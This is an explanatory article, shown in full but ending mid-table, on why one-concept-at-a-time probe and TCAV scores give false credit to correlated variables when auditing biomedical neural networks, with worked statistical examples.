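# Why one-at-a-time concept explanations fail when biomedical variables are correlated

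## Concepts, probes and concept vectors

Concept-based explanation methods describe what a trained neural network has learned in terms people already use. They give a score to a variable, such as a patient's sex or the presence of a ruler beside a mole, whereas other methods highlight pixels. In medicine, researchers use them largely to look for problems in a network before it is used on patients.

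An auditor might want to know whether a network that estimates people's age from brain scans relies on anything other than the ageing of the brain. To test this, the auditor fits a small statistical model that predicts other facts about each person from the network's output, and finds that it predicts employment status well. Because retired people tend to be older than working people, an age estimate is enough to make a fair guess at who has retired, so the result doesn't show that the network has found a trace of working life in the brain. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) reports this same result and found no evidence that its network depended on employment status.

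A network processes an input in layers, and the layer representation is the list of numbers (activations) that one layer produces for that input. The list may hold a single number, as at the output of the brain-age network, or a thousand or more. A concept is a human-understandable variable annotated for each sample. The outcome is the variable that the network learned to predict, here age. The auditing dataset is a set of held-out samples with concept annotations, on which the auditor computes the scores. It may differ from the training data. Two variables that were unrelated in training may be strongly correlated in the auditing dataset, which can change a concept's score even though the network is the same.

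### Linear probes

The small model in the example is a linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named the method and compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many points without disturbing what they measure. They fitted probes to the network's own classes but noted that other labels would also work. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces a similar practice in language research to two 2015 papers that predicted grammatical properties from word representations.

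To fit a probe, the auditor runs every sample in the auditing dataset through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and stores the activations h of one layer. Next to each h goes the annotated value c of the concept. The probe is a weighted sum of the activations,

ĉ = w · h + b,

and fitting means choosing the weights w and the constant b that bring ĉ closest to c. For a continuous concept such as blood pressure this is ordinary least-squares regression. For a category, logistic regression turns the same kind of weighted sum into a probability.

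The score has to come from samples that were not used in the fit. Rane and colleagues split the auditing data into three parts, fit on two, score on the third, and average the scores over the three choices of held-out part. This matters because a layer can have far more units than the dataset has people. Alain and Bengio mention early layers with a few million features and warn that a probe that overfits on so many features gives meaningless readings.

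For continuous concepts the usual score is R². Someone who knows nothing about the activations can do no better than guess the concept's mean for everybody, and the average squared error of that guess is the concept's variance. R² is the share of this error that the probe removes:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of guessing the mean).

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than predicting the mean. The value can be negative on held-out samples if the probe predicts worse than the mean.

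For categories the simplest score is accuracy, the share of correct guesses, but it flatters a probe when one category dominates. In the sample that Rane and colleagues drew from UK Biobank, a large British health study, 89% of people were right-handed, so a probe that answers "right-handed" every time is 89% accurate. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p for the observed agreement and q for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each answer occurs,

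κ = (p − q) / (1 − q),

and the constant answer gets κ = 0.

Probes are kept linear because a more flexible probe may memorise its training labels, in which case a high score reflects the probe more than the network. Belinkov reviews experiments with randomised labels in which non-linear probes showed this weakness more than linear ones. However, a linear probe can miss a concept that the network represents non-linearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects such cases, including language models that represent the days of the week in a circle. The survey also reports that accuracy can depend heavily on how the concept is defined. In a model trained on games of Othello, linear probes for "black or white piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece or yours" reached 99%. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that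 a layer lacks the information.

### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method that, unlike a probe's score, involves the network's prediction. It starts much like a probe. The auditor collects inputs that show the concept and a second set, usually of random inputs, passes both through the network up to the chosen layer, and fits a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples.

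The second step, testing with CAVs (TCAV), asks how the output responds to movement along that vector. Write f(x) for the layer's activations on input x, h_k for the rest of the network, from that layer up to its score for class k, and v for the CAV scaled to length one. The sensitivity of class k to the concept, for this one input, is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h_k(f(x) + εv) − h_k(f(x))] / ε = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v.

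S(x) measures how fast the class score changes when the activations move a very small distance towards the concept. The TCAV score is the share of inputs belonging to class k for which S(x) is positive. If the move raises the melanoma score for 80 out of 100 melanoma images, the TCAV score is 0.8. A TCAV score near 0.5 indicates no consistent effect, and one near 0 means that moving towards the concept nearly always lowers the class score.

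The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S(x), so a tiny but consistent effect scores as highly as a large one. At the last hidden layer, the class score is typically a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient is the same for every input and a single CAV can only produce a TCAV score of 0 or 1.

Any two sets of images yield a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the CAV many times, typically 500, against different random sets, and discard the concept if its scores do not differ significantly from 0.5 in a t-test. This screens out directions with no stable meaning, but does little to catch a direction that represents two related concepts at once. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call this entanglement in *Explaining Explainability*.

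In an early medical application of TCAV, Kim and colleagues tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina. The signs that doctors look for at grade 4 had high TCAV scores for that grade. For grade 1, a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with more advanced disease scored fairly high, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. This match makes it plausible that TCAV had found something the network relied on, but doesn't prove it, because other signs of grade 2 would produce the same pattern.

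Many medical concepts are measurements, which fit badly into "present" and "absent". For these, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replaced the classifier with a least-squares regression of the measurement on the activations. The resulting regression concept vector points towards larger values, of the area of cell nuclei for instance, and the sensitivity is the same directional derivative as before. They also proposed a summary that keeps the size of the effect:

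Br = R² × (mean of the sensitivities / their standard deviation).

This shrinks the score of a concept that the layer encodes poorly, or whose effect varies a great deal from image to image.

Graziani and colleagues tested the method on a network that separates tumour from non-tumour tissue in breast lymph-node samples. Contrast, a texture measure taken inside the nuclei, had a TCAV score of 0.75, in line with what pathologists look for when they grade tumours. Before fitting any vectors, they had computed the plain correlation between each measure and the network's output, and contrast had the largest, at 0.41. The vector scores followed the same pattern as those correlations. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because a plain correlation cannot distinguish a network that responds to contrast from one that responds to something else that varies with contrast.

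### Encoded, used, causal

People interpret a high concept score in three ways. The first is that the layer encodes the concept, which means the concept can be recovered from the activations. How well it can be recovered is called its decodability. The second is that the network uses the concept, so its prediction would change if the concept changed and everything else stayed the same. The third and strongest is that the concept causes the outcome in the world. A linear probe supports only the first interpretation.

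Chest X-rays show how wide the gap can be. The researchers behind an earlier study had taken networks trained to detect disease, frozen them, and fitted a new last layer to predict the patient's race. It worked, and they concluded that such networks were likely to be working racial cues into their decisions. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, repeated the test with some networks for which that conclusion could not hold. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member (0.5 is guessing). For the three racial groups in the data:

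| Network under the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on X-rays of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on X-rays of White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, never trained | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had never seen an X-ray, so it cannot have learned to diagnose by race, yet the race probe scored about as well on it as on the disease detectors. Information about race is present in the image, and much of it survives almost any processing. The disease detectors may still use race, but the probe's score cannot show that they do.

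Glocker and colleagues give a toy example of a network that sorts objects by colour, but whose features would also separate shapes perfectly with a different set of weights. A probe for shape would be perfectly accurate even though the network doesn't use shape to sort. They conclude that successful probing is a necessary but not sufficient condition for the network using a concept, and compare the probe to a diagnostic test that detects every case but has an unknown false-positive rate. The claim of necessity is safest at the last hidden layer, where the network's own final step is also linear. In earlier layers, a network could use a concept that a linear probe fails to find.

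The reason, as Belinkov points out, is that the probe and the network learn separately. Once the auditor has stored the activations, the network's original task plays no further part. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) came to the same view about language models in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They decomposed a probe for true and false statements and found that the features most aligned with it did not necessarily drive the model's behaviour. TCAV comes closer to measuring what the network uses, because the calculation includes the network's output, but it tests movement along a fitted direction that may not represent the concept alone.

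Neither method can show what causes what in the world. Retirement does not make people older, whatever a probe finds. A network can also depend heavily on a feature that does not cause the outcome it predicts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that did well on scans from familiar hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and relied largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

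Such a variable is a shortcut. The network relies on it because it was correlated with the outcome in the training data, though it is not the intended signal. (Geirhos and colleagues apply the word to the decision rule, while audits tend to apply it to the variable.) A confounder is a variable that influences both the input data and the outcome. For example, sex may affect both the anatomy in a brain scan and the likelihood of a diagnosis, so a network could use sex to predict the diagnosis. The confounder becomes a shortcut only if the network does use it. A false positive occurs when a method assigns appreciable importance to a concept on which the network does not depend. Employment status in the brain-age audit appears to be an example.

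### Many concepts at once

An auditor in biomedicine rarely has only one possible shortcut to check. A shortcut might come from who the patients are, how they live, what other illnesses they have or how the hospital took the scan. None of these methods can find a concept that nobody annotated, so it is sensible to test every concept on record. Rane and colleagues used 30 concepts for each of their brain-scan networks, including household income, cholesterol, reaction time, tobacco use, imaging site and the position of the scanner table. For pathology, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists dead tissue, infiltrating immune cells and dividing cells among the concepts that a pathologist would recognise.

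These variables are correlated. The correlation r measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Its square is the share of one variable's variance that a linear fit to the other explains, so r = 0.5 means that a quarter of the variance is explained. In the UK Biobank sample, even the date of the scan and the position of the scanner table had an absolute correlation of about 0.5, and age correlated with several social, medical and cognitive variables.

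Probes and CAVs normally give each concept a univariate score, one computed without reference to any other concept. Regression with several predictors works differently. Suppose the activation of one unit is the quantity to explain, with age and income as predictors:

activation = b₀ + b₁ · age + b₂ · income + error.

Here b₁ is the expected change in activation for one more year of age among people with the same income. Age alone might explain 25% of the activation's variance, and income alone 9%. If the two are uncorrelated, together they explain 34%. If they are correlated, the total is usually smaller, because part of the variance each explains is the same, and the regression doesn't determine which variable that part should be attributed to. The stronger the correlation, the fewer people differ in one variable but not the other, which makes b₁ and b₂ harder to estimate separately, a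 problem called collinearity.

This regression also reverses a probe's predictors and target. A probe predicts one concept from the activations, leaving out the other 29. With the activations as the target, all 30 concepts and the outcome can be predictors in the same regression. For a layer with many units, the auditor puts the units on a common scale, fits one such regression per unit and averages the R² values.

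## Why scoring one concept at a time credits its correlates

Suppose that the activation h of one unit depends on a person's sex and on none of the auditor's other concepts. Write s for sex, and put both h and s on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1:

h = 0.8 · s + e.

The noise e has variance 0.36 and is unrelated to every concept. The auditor also knows each person's income, on the same scale. In the auditing dataset, income has a correlation of 0.5 with sex but no effect of its own on h, so among people of the same sex, rich and poor have the same average activation.

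A concept's marginal R² is the share of variance it explains when it is the only predictor. For a single unit, this is the squared correlation between the concept and h. Sex has a correlation of 0.8 with h, so its marginal R² is 0.64. Income has a correlation of 0.5 with sex and is related to h only through sex, so its correlation with h is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and its marginal R² is 0.16. An auditor who looked only at income would report that it explains 16% of the unit's variance, when its true contribution is zero. Reversing the regression doesn't help, because a squared correlation is the same in both directions, so a linear probe that predicts income from h also gets an R² of 0.16.

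A regression on both sex and income recovers coefficients of 0.8 for sex and 0 for income. Its R² is 0.64, the same as for sex alone. A concept's unique R² is the drop in R² when that concept is removed from a model containing all the concepts. It is 0 for income and 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48 for sex. Either variable could explain the remaining 0.16, and joint methods differ in how they divide this shared variance.

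### Omitted-variable bias

Income's false credit is a case of a well-known error in regression. A formula named after the statistician William Cochran relates the slope from a regression with one predictor to the slopes from a regression with two:

slope of h on income alone = (slope of h on income, with sex in the model) + (slope of sex on income) × (slope of h on sex, with income in the model).

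In the example, this gives 0.4 = 0 + 0.5 × 0.8. Econometricians call the product omitted-variable bias. Rane and colleagues attribute false positives in univariate concept scores to this bias.

*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, derives the formula by algebra alone, with no assumptions about how the data arose. It holds exactly in every sample, so a bigger auditing dataset does not remove the bias. With more people, the auditor merely gets a more precise estimate of 0.4. The same textbook gives a formula for the partial correlation, which is the correlation between two variables after a regression has removed what a third explains in each:

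r(h, income | sex) = [r(h, income) − r(h, sex) · r(income, sex)] / √[(1 − r(h, sex)²)(1 − r(income, sex)²)].

The numerator is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, so income carries no linear information about the activation once sex is known.

Ranking concepts by marginal R² works when the unit depends on one concept, as when sex came out well ahead of income, but it can fail when the unit depends on several. Suppose that h depends equally on four uncorrelated concepts, with a coefficient of 0.4 each, and that a fifth concept has no effect but a correlation of 0.45 with each of the four. Each concept that matters has a marginal R² of 0.16. The fifth has a correlation of 4 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.72 with h and a marginal R² of 0.52, so the only irrelevant concept ranks first by a wide margin. A composite measure, such as an index of neighbourhood deprivation, could easily correlate with several relevant concepts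 in this way while having no effect itself.

Fan and Lv (2008), in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*, gave the same warning about ranking variables by their marginal correlations with the response. An unimportant variable can correlate highly with the response because it is correlated with important ones, and they note that this problem usually grows with the number of variables. They still recommend such a ranking as a first step when there are thousands of candidates, for example in genomics, to shorten the list without losing important variables. A joint method then chooses among the remaining variables, but concept audits often omit this second step.

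The bias can also hide a concept that matters. Suppose that the activation rises with s and falls with body weight w, and that the correlation between s and w is again 0.5:

h = 0.8 · s − 0.4 · w + e,

with the noise now set to keep the variance of h at 1. The correlation of weight with h is −0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0, so its marginal R² is 0. Yet among people of the same sex, one standard deviation more weight lowers the expected activation by 0.4, and the unique R² of weight is 0.12. Dutta and Roy (2017), in *A note on marginal correlation based screening*, showed that such losses don't need contrived data. With normally distributed predictors and either of two simple correlation patterns, they found that important variables fail the screen with high probability. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) likewise warns that variables which matter jointly can look weak or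 irrelevant one at a time.

### More concepts, more false credit

Suppose a thorough auditor adds concepts until there are 20 variables like income, each with a correlation of 0.5 with sex and no effect on h. Each has a marginal R² of 0.16, so together with sex the scores sum to 0.64 + 20 × 0.16 = 3.84. Shares of one unit's variance cannot sum to more than 1. The total is too large because each proxy's marginal score counts again part of the variance that sex explains.

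To compare methods with different scales, Rane and colleagues divide each concept's score by the sum of all the scores. After this normalisation, the share of sex is 0.64 / 3.84, or one sixth, and variables that do nothing hold the other five sixths. In general, with m proxies that each have a correlation of r with sex,

share of sex = 0.64 / (0.64 + m · 0.64 · r²) = 1 / (1 + m · r²).

| Number of proxies | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
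|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 80% | 61% |
| 5 | 83% | 44% | 24% |
| 20 | 56% | 17% | 7% |
| 29 | 46% | 12% | 5% |

The last row is for a set of 30 concepts. Even at r = 0.2, where each proxy has a marginal R² below 0.03, sex accounts for less than half of the total.

The 0.64 cancels out of the formula, so the normalised share is the same whether the unit responds weakly or strongly to sex, as long as sex is the only concept that matters and the sample is large enough for noise to be negligible. The raw scores preserve this difference, but they give the auditor a list of 21 concepts that all appear to matter. In simulations, Rane and colleagues found that the errors of univariate methods grew with the number of concepts.

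### Why significance tests do not remove the correlates

Significance tests do not reliably discard proxies in large samples, because even very weak correlations pass. At the usual 5% level, a correlation is significant if its absolute value exceeds about 1.96/√n, where n is the number of people. With 5,000 people, as in Rane and colleagues' brain-age audit, the threshold is about 0.03, or less than 0.1% of the variance. In the worked example, income would be a significant predictor of h even if its correlation with sex were only 0.035.

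The same audit had 31 variables, counting age, which form 465 pairs. If none of the variables were related, about 23 pairs would pass a 5% significance test by chance. The Bonferroni correction for multiple tests divides the 5% by 465, but this raises the threshold only to a correlation of about 0.055. Most real associations worth recording between lifestyle, health and social position are larger than that.

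In *Clustered Environments and Randomized Genes*, Davey Smith, Lawlor and colleagues (2007) counted such associations in a study of 4,286 British women aged 60 to 79. They correlated 96 behavioural, social and physiological variables with one another, adjusting for age. Of the 4,560 pairs, 2,036 (45%) were significant at the 1% level, where chance alone would produce about 46. At the 0.01% level, 1,378 were significant, where chance would produce fewer than one. Most of the correlations were weak, with a median size of 0.08 among those significant at 1%. The researchers also tested 23 genetic variants against the same 96 variables and found 27 of 2,208 pairs significant at 1%, close to the 22 expected by chance. A faulty test is therefore unlikely to explain the 2,036 significant correlations, most of which reflect real but small relationships among the women's circumstances, behaviour and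 health.

Brain imaging samples are now so large that p-values are a poor guide to the strength of a correlation. *Image processing and Quality Control for the first 10,000 brain imaging datasets*, which describes UK Biobank's imaging data, reports about 8 million correlations between brain measures and other variables, and notes that p-values below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ are possible because there are so many participants. With 10,000 people, a correlation of about 0.21 is enough to give such a p-value, though it explains only about 4% of the variance.

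A stricter threshold would not solve the problem, because the test gives the right result for the hypothesis it tests. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, distinguish two null hypotheses about a concept. The marginal hypothesis is that the network's output is independent of the concept, and the conditional hypothesis is that the output is independent of the concept once all the other concepts are known. In their example, the output of a network that recognises dogs may be related to the presence of a stick, because dogs often appear with sticks, but be independent of the stick given that the image contains a tail and paws.

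In the worked example, the marginal hypothesis for income is false and the conditional one is true. A valid test of the marginal hypothesis should reject it, and with enough data it nearly always will. That rejection is statistically correct, and becomes a false positive only when the auditor takes it as evidence that the network depends on income.

Large correlations also arise by chance in small samples. Fan and Lv simulated datasets of 60 samples and 1,000 variables that were independent by construction, and found that the largest correlation between any two variables could be very high. Significance tests with a suitable correction guard against this error.

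### When the outcome is the correlate

So far the false credit has come from another concept. It can also come from the outcome, which any accurate network has to represent. Suppose that a network predicts age perfectly, so that its output ŷ equals the true age y for everyone in the auditing dataset. A probe then tries to predict some concept c from ŷ. Its R² is the squared correlation between c and ŷ, and since ŷ = y,

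R² = r(c, ŷ)² = r(c, y)².

If a network predicts age perfectly, each concept's score is its squared correlation with age, so a concept with a correlation of 0.6 scores 0.36 and one with a correlation of 0.3 scores 0.09. The auditor could calculate both scores from the cohort's records without running the network. Two such networks would get identical scores for every concept, even if one used the shape of the brain and the other used a scanner artefact. The scores therefore describe the cohort and contain no information about how the network predicts age.

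If ŷ equals y for every person, any statistic computed from the outputs, the outcome and the concepts depends only on the cohort, so even joint methods cannot distinguish the two networks. To tell them apart, the auditor would need to examine earlier layers, change the inputs, or find people for whom the two explanations predict different outputs.

Real networks make errors, but the argument carries over in a weaker form. Assume that the output has no linear relation to the concept beyond what age accounts for, so that their partial correlation given age is zero. The formula for partial correlation then gives

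r(c, ŷ)² = r(ŷ, y)² × r(c, y)².

With r(ŷ, y)² = 0.75, roughly the accuracy of Rane and colleagues' brain-age network, a concept with a correlation of 0.6 with age would score 0.75 × 0.36 = 0.27 without any direct connection to the output. If further training raised the network's accuracy from 0.5 to 0.75, the same concept's score would rise from 0.18 to 0.27. The rise would come only from better age prediction, but someone who took probe scores as a measure of shortcuts would conclude that the network now relied more on the concept.

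The auditor can compare the concept's score with this product. If the concept scored 0.40 where the product is 0.27, the output would be related to the concept beyond what age explains, although that relation might still come through another concept. At a hidden layer from which a linear probe can recover age exactly, the concept's score is at least r(c, y)², because its probe can always use the direction that encodes age. The same minimum applies to every correlate of the outcome, however the network arrived at its prediction.

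### Different scores for the same network

The correlations in these formulas come from the auditing dataset, so a network with fixed weights can get different scores at different hospitals. Suppose income has a correlation of 0.2 with sex at one hospital and 0.6 at another. For the unit in the worked example, the marginal R² of income is 0.64 × 0.04 = 0.03 at the first hospital and 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.23 at the second. Rane and colleagues produced this effect by auditing a skin-cancer network with nine datasets, which differed in how strongly an artificial microscope artefact was associated with melanoma. The probe's score for the artefact rose with that association, although the artefact was absent from the network's training data.

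A more flexible probe would have the same weakness. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures the mutual information between the representation and the concept, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information depends on how often each combination of representation and concept occurs, and therefore on who is in the dataset.

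Marginal R² also varies across datasets for concepts that the network does depend on. If 90% of the people in the auditing dataset were men, sex would vary less, and its marginal R² for the same unit would fall from 0.64 to 0.39. The scores of joint methods change as well, since they too are shares of variance in a particular sample. But in the linear example, the coefficient and unique R² of income are zero at every hospital, apart from sampling error, whereas its marginal R² is zero only where income and sex are uncorrelated.

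### Decodability and share of variance

With a single unit, it made no difference whether the concept predicted the activation or the activation predicted the concept, but with many units it makes a large difference. A layer might have 100 units, all scaled to variance 1, with one unit equal to sex and the other 99 unrelated to it. A probe can predict everybody's sex from that one unit, so its score is perfect. In the other direction, sex explains all of that unit's variance and none of the others', so it explains 1% of the layer's variance. If 50 units equaled sex and the other 50 were unrelated to it, sex would explain 50% of the variance, and the probe's score would still be perfect.

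The same property raises the scores of proxies. If a layer encodes sex exactly, a probe for income, which has a correlation of 0.5 with sex, can reach an R² of 0.5² = 0.25, whether sex occupies one unit or 50. If the layer encodes several concepts, the probe combines them. The unused fifth concept from the earlier example has a correlation of 0.45 with each of four uncorrelated concepts, so a probe for it would reach an R² of 4 × 0.45² = 0.81 at any layer that encodes all four.

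A concept may be decodable even when it is unrelated to anything else. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this in language networks by adding a property to the training data as random noise, unrelated to the task. Probes still recovered it well above chance. Networks with fewer units did the task about as accurately but gave lower probe scores, which suggests that the larger ones had spare room for irrelevant information to survive. Controlling for other concepts would not remove such a score, because the layer does contain the property, though the property might account for very little of the layer's variance.

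Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, compared how accurately probes recover a variable from a speech network's activations with how much that variable helps explain those activations. In wav2vec2, a network pre-trained on audio recordings, probes recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer and after adjustment for unequal group sizes. Shen and colleagues then predicted the activations from speaker, sounds, acoustic measurements, grammar and vocabulary together. They removed one group of variables at a time and recorded how much the unexplained variance rose. It rose more when they removed the speech sounds than when they removed the speaker, which reversed the ranking by probe accuracy.

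The contrast was sharper in a version of the network that Shen and colleagues had trained further to identify speakers. Probes could still recover speech sounds from its top layers with non-trivial accuracy, but removing the sounds from the reversed regression made almost no difference, while removing the speaker left nearly all the variance unexplained. They caution that a group's contribution also depends on how many variables it contains and how detailed they are, so these rankings are approximate.

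Including the other concepts in the model corrects for their correlation with the one being scored. Reversing the regression is not enough on its own, since marginal R² already has the activation as its target and still gave income 0.16. A concept that explains a small share of the variance can still be important. In the layer of 100 units, for example, the network's final step could put all its weight on the one unit that carries sex.

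Decodability is especially misleading when an auditor compares layers. Suppose this layer is the last before the output, which is again 0.8 · s + e, with e now built from the other 99 units. The share of variance that sex explains rises from 1% at the layer to 64% at the output, because the network discards most of the other information in the layer. Yet the R² of a probe for sex falls from 1.00 to 0.64, which makes it look as if the network were discarding sex.

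Scores for concepts of different types are also hard to compare. For example, a layer might encode sex exactly but contain no other information about income. If the auditor records income as an amount, the probe's R² is 0.25. If the auditor records it as above or below the median, the probe does best by guessing from sex. When income is normally distributed within each sex, that guess is right for 72% of people, and Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected score for categories, is 0.44. The score is three quarters higher only because the auditor coded income differently. Dividing R² and kappa by a common total, as in the normalisation above, puts them on one scale, but they still measure different things.

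### What univariate scores are good for

Defenders of probes can reply that a probe is meant to measure whether a layer encodes a concept, and that these objections concern a different question. On this view, income counts as encoded even if it can be predicted from the layer only because the layer contains information about sex. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) treats such prediction as a legitimate aim in its own right and compares it to predicting clinical disorders from brain recordings.

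Privacy is the clearest case where a univariate score is enough. A hospital might want to share layer representations with an outside company instead of the scans, and need to know how well the company could infer a patient's income or psychiatric history from them. An inference made through correlated variables harms the patient just as much as a direct one. A joint score would be the wrong measure because it would give income zero and suggest that sharing is safe. Shen and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of ordinary probes, say that they can be indispensable for finding out whether a network stores sensitive information such as a speaker's identity. The auditing dataset should resemble the population whose privacy is at stake. If the company already knows each patient's sex, the hospital instead needs to know how much the representation adds, and a univariate score is no longer sufficient.

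With enough people and a properly validated probe, an R² near zero means that no weighted sum of the layer's activations tracks the concept in that population, so the layer does not encode it linearly there. An auditor with 30 concepts could use low scores to set some of them aside. However, a low score is weaker evidence that the model does not use the concept. In the body weight example, the output responded to weight, but the correlation with sex cancelled the effect and left a score of zero. The risk of such cancellation is greatest at a single output. An earlier layer that holds sex and weight in separate units would give weight a high score, so hidden layers are worth probing before dismissing a concept.

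There is also some evidence that moderate correlations do little harm. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) trained probes and other methods on data with known concepts and varied the correlation between pairs of them. The probes identified the concepts about equally well at correlations up to 0.5, and less well beyond that. This is reassuring for finding a concept that the network represents, but it doesn't rule out crediting a concept that it doesn't. In the worked example, income had no representation of its own and still scored 0.16 at a correlation of 0.5.

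Not every suspicious score is false. Many words belong almost exclusively to one grammatical category, so a probe for grammar might succeed just by recognising words. Shen and colleagues checked this in one text network and two speech networks. In all three, removing grammar raised the unexplained variance even when vocabulary stayed in the model, so grammar contributed something beyond vocabulary. The univariate score alone could not have shown this, because it was also compatible with grammar adding nothing.

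## Why a fitted concept direction mixes correlated variables

TCAV takes the network's output into account, but it can still give false credit, as probes do, because the auditor has to estimate the concept direction from data. If the direction fitted for income also points partly towards sex, moving along it changes both, and a network that uses only sex will appear to respond to income.

### Filters and patterns

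Neuroscientists met this problem in brain recordings. They fit linear decoders that work out what a person is doing, for instance whether someone is imagining a movement of the left or the right hand, and it is tempting to treat the decoder's weights as a map of the brain areas involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained why this can go badly wrong. Suppose that one channel records the signal of interest s plus a heartbeat d, and that a second channel records only the heartbeat:

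x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d.

The best decoder subtracts the second channel from the first, which leaves the signal s. Its weights are 1 and −1, equal in magnitude, even though the second channel contains none of the signal. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

The irrelevant channel can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, two classes have means of 1.5 and −1.5 in the first channel and the same mean in the second, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second has 0.04. The best weighted sum of the two has a correlation of 0.92, and in that sum the second channel has twice the weight of the first.

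Haufe and colleagues call such weights a filter. A filter is a recipe for extracting the signal, so it has to cancel noise as well as pick up signal. An activation pattern describes something else, namely how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a linear decoder with weights w, the pattern is, up to a constant,

a = Σw,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels. Each entry of a is the covariance between one channel and the decoder's output. In the example with weights of 1 and 2, the pattern is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in the first channel only.

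Li, Segel and colleagues (2024), in *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results*, used brain scans to predict the ages of 965 adults from 55,278 measures of how closely the activity of two brain regions rises and falls together. The model's raw weights linked age to different brain systems than simple correlations did. Converting the weights into patterns brought the results closer to the correlations.

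A linear probe is a decoder whose channels are the units of a layer, and the standard CAV is the probe's weight vector. The CAV is therefore a filter, but TCAV uses it as a pattern, on the assumption that the activations move along it when the concept becomes more present.

### Suppressor variables

The heartbeat channel is a suppressor variable. It has no relation to the target, but a model predicts better with it because it removes noise from another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to a target z that is either 1 or −1 and two features,

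x₁ = z + η
x₂ = η.

If the noise η is normal with variance 1 and independent of z, the sign of x₁ gives the right class 84% of the time. The sign of x₂ is right half the time, no better than a coin. The difference x₁ − x₂ is always right. The variance of x₁ is 2, the variance of x₂ is 1 and their covariance is 1, so the conversion from weights to pattern gives

first entry: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
second entry: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0.

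In the paper's more general model, the noise has standard deviation s₁ in the informative feature and s₂ in the suppressor, with correlation c between the two. The best classifier gives the suppressor −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight of the informative feature, so the suppressor drops out only when c is zero. With the noise variances used in the paper's plots, 0.8 and 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 is enough to make the two weights about equal in size.

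An earlier paper, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2022), describes a blood marker that indicates a disease but has different normal levels in men and women. The disease is equally common in both sexes. A good diagnostic model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees that sex influences the model's prediction may wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease.

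Whether the weight on sex is misleading depends on what the auditor wants to know. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the target, and by that standard the weight is misleading. But the model uses sex, since its diagnosis would change if someone altered the patient's recorded sex, and a pattern entry of zero would not show this. The weights are therefore the better guide for an auditor looking for shortcuts in a diagnostic model.

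A CAV's weights belong to the probe, not the network, so a large weight on a suppressor doesn't show that the network uses it. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are two units in a layer, z is the concept and the network's output is −x₂. The output is then noise unrelated to the concept. The CAV, scaled to length one, is (0.71, −0.71), and the gradient of the output is (0, −1). Their dot product is 0.71 for every input, so the TCAV score is 1, the maximum. Along the pattern (1, 0), the sensitivity is 0, which is correct. A filter such as the CAV can therefore produce a false positive for a concept that is uncorrelated with everything the network uses.

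### A probe that does not need the correlate still uses it

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe may use other variables even when the layer encodes the concept cleanly. Their Lemma 3.1 concerns a layer that favours the probe as much as possible. The layer keeps the concept's features and the features for the network's main task in separate units, and the concept's features alone separate the two concept labels perfectly. The activations are centred on zero. The auditor trains a max-margin probe, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest samples.

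A clean probe uses only the concept's features. The lemma also assumes that the task features can separate the concept labels among the samples nearest to the clean probe's boundary. If they can, the max-margin probe gives the task features non-zero weight.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate their results with gender as the concept and profession as the task. Four samples are enough to see the effect:

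| Gender label | Gender feature | Profession feature |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 0.5 |
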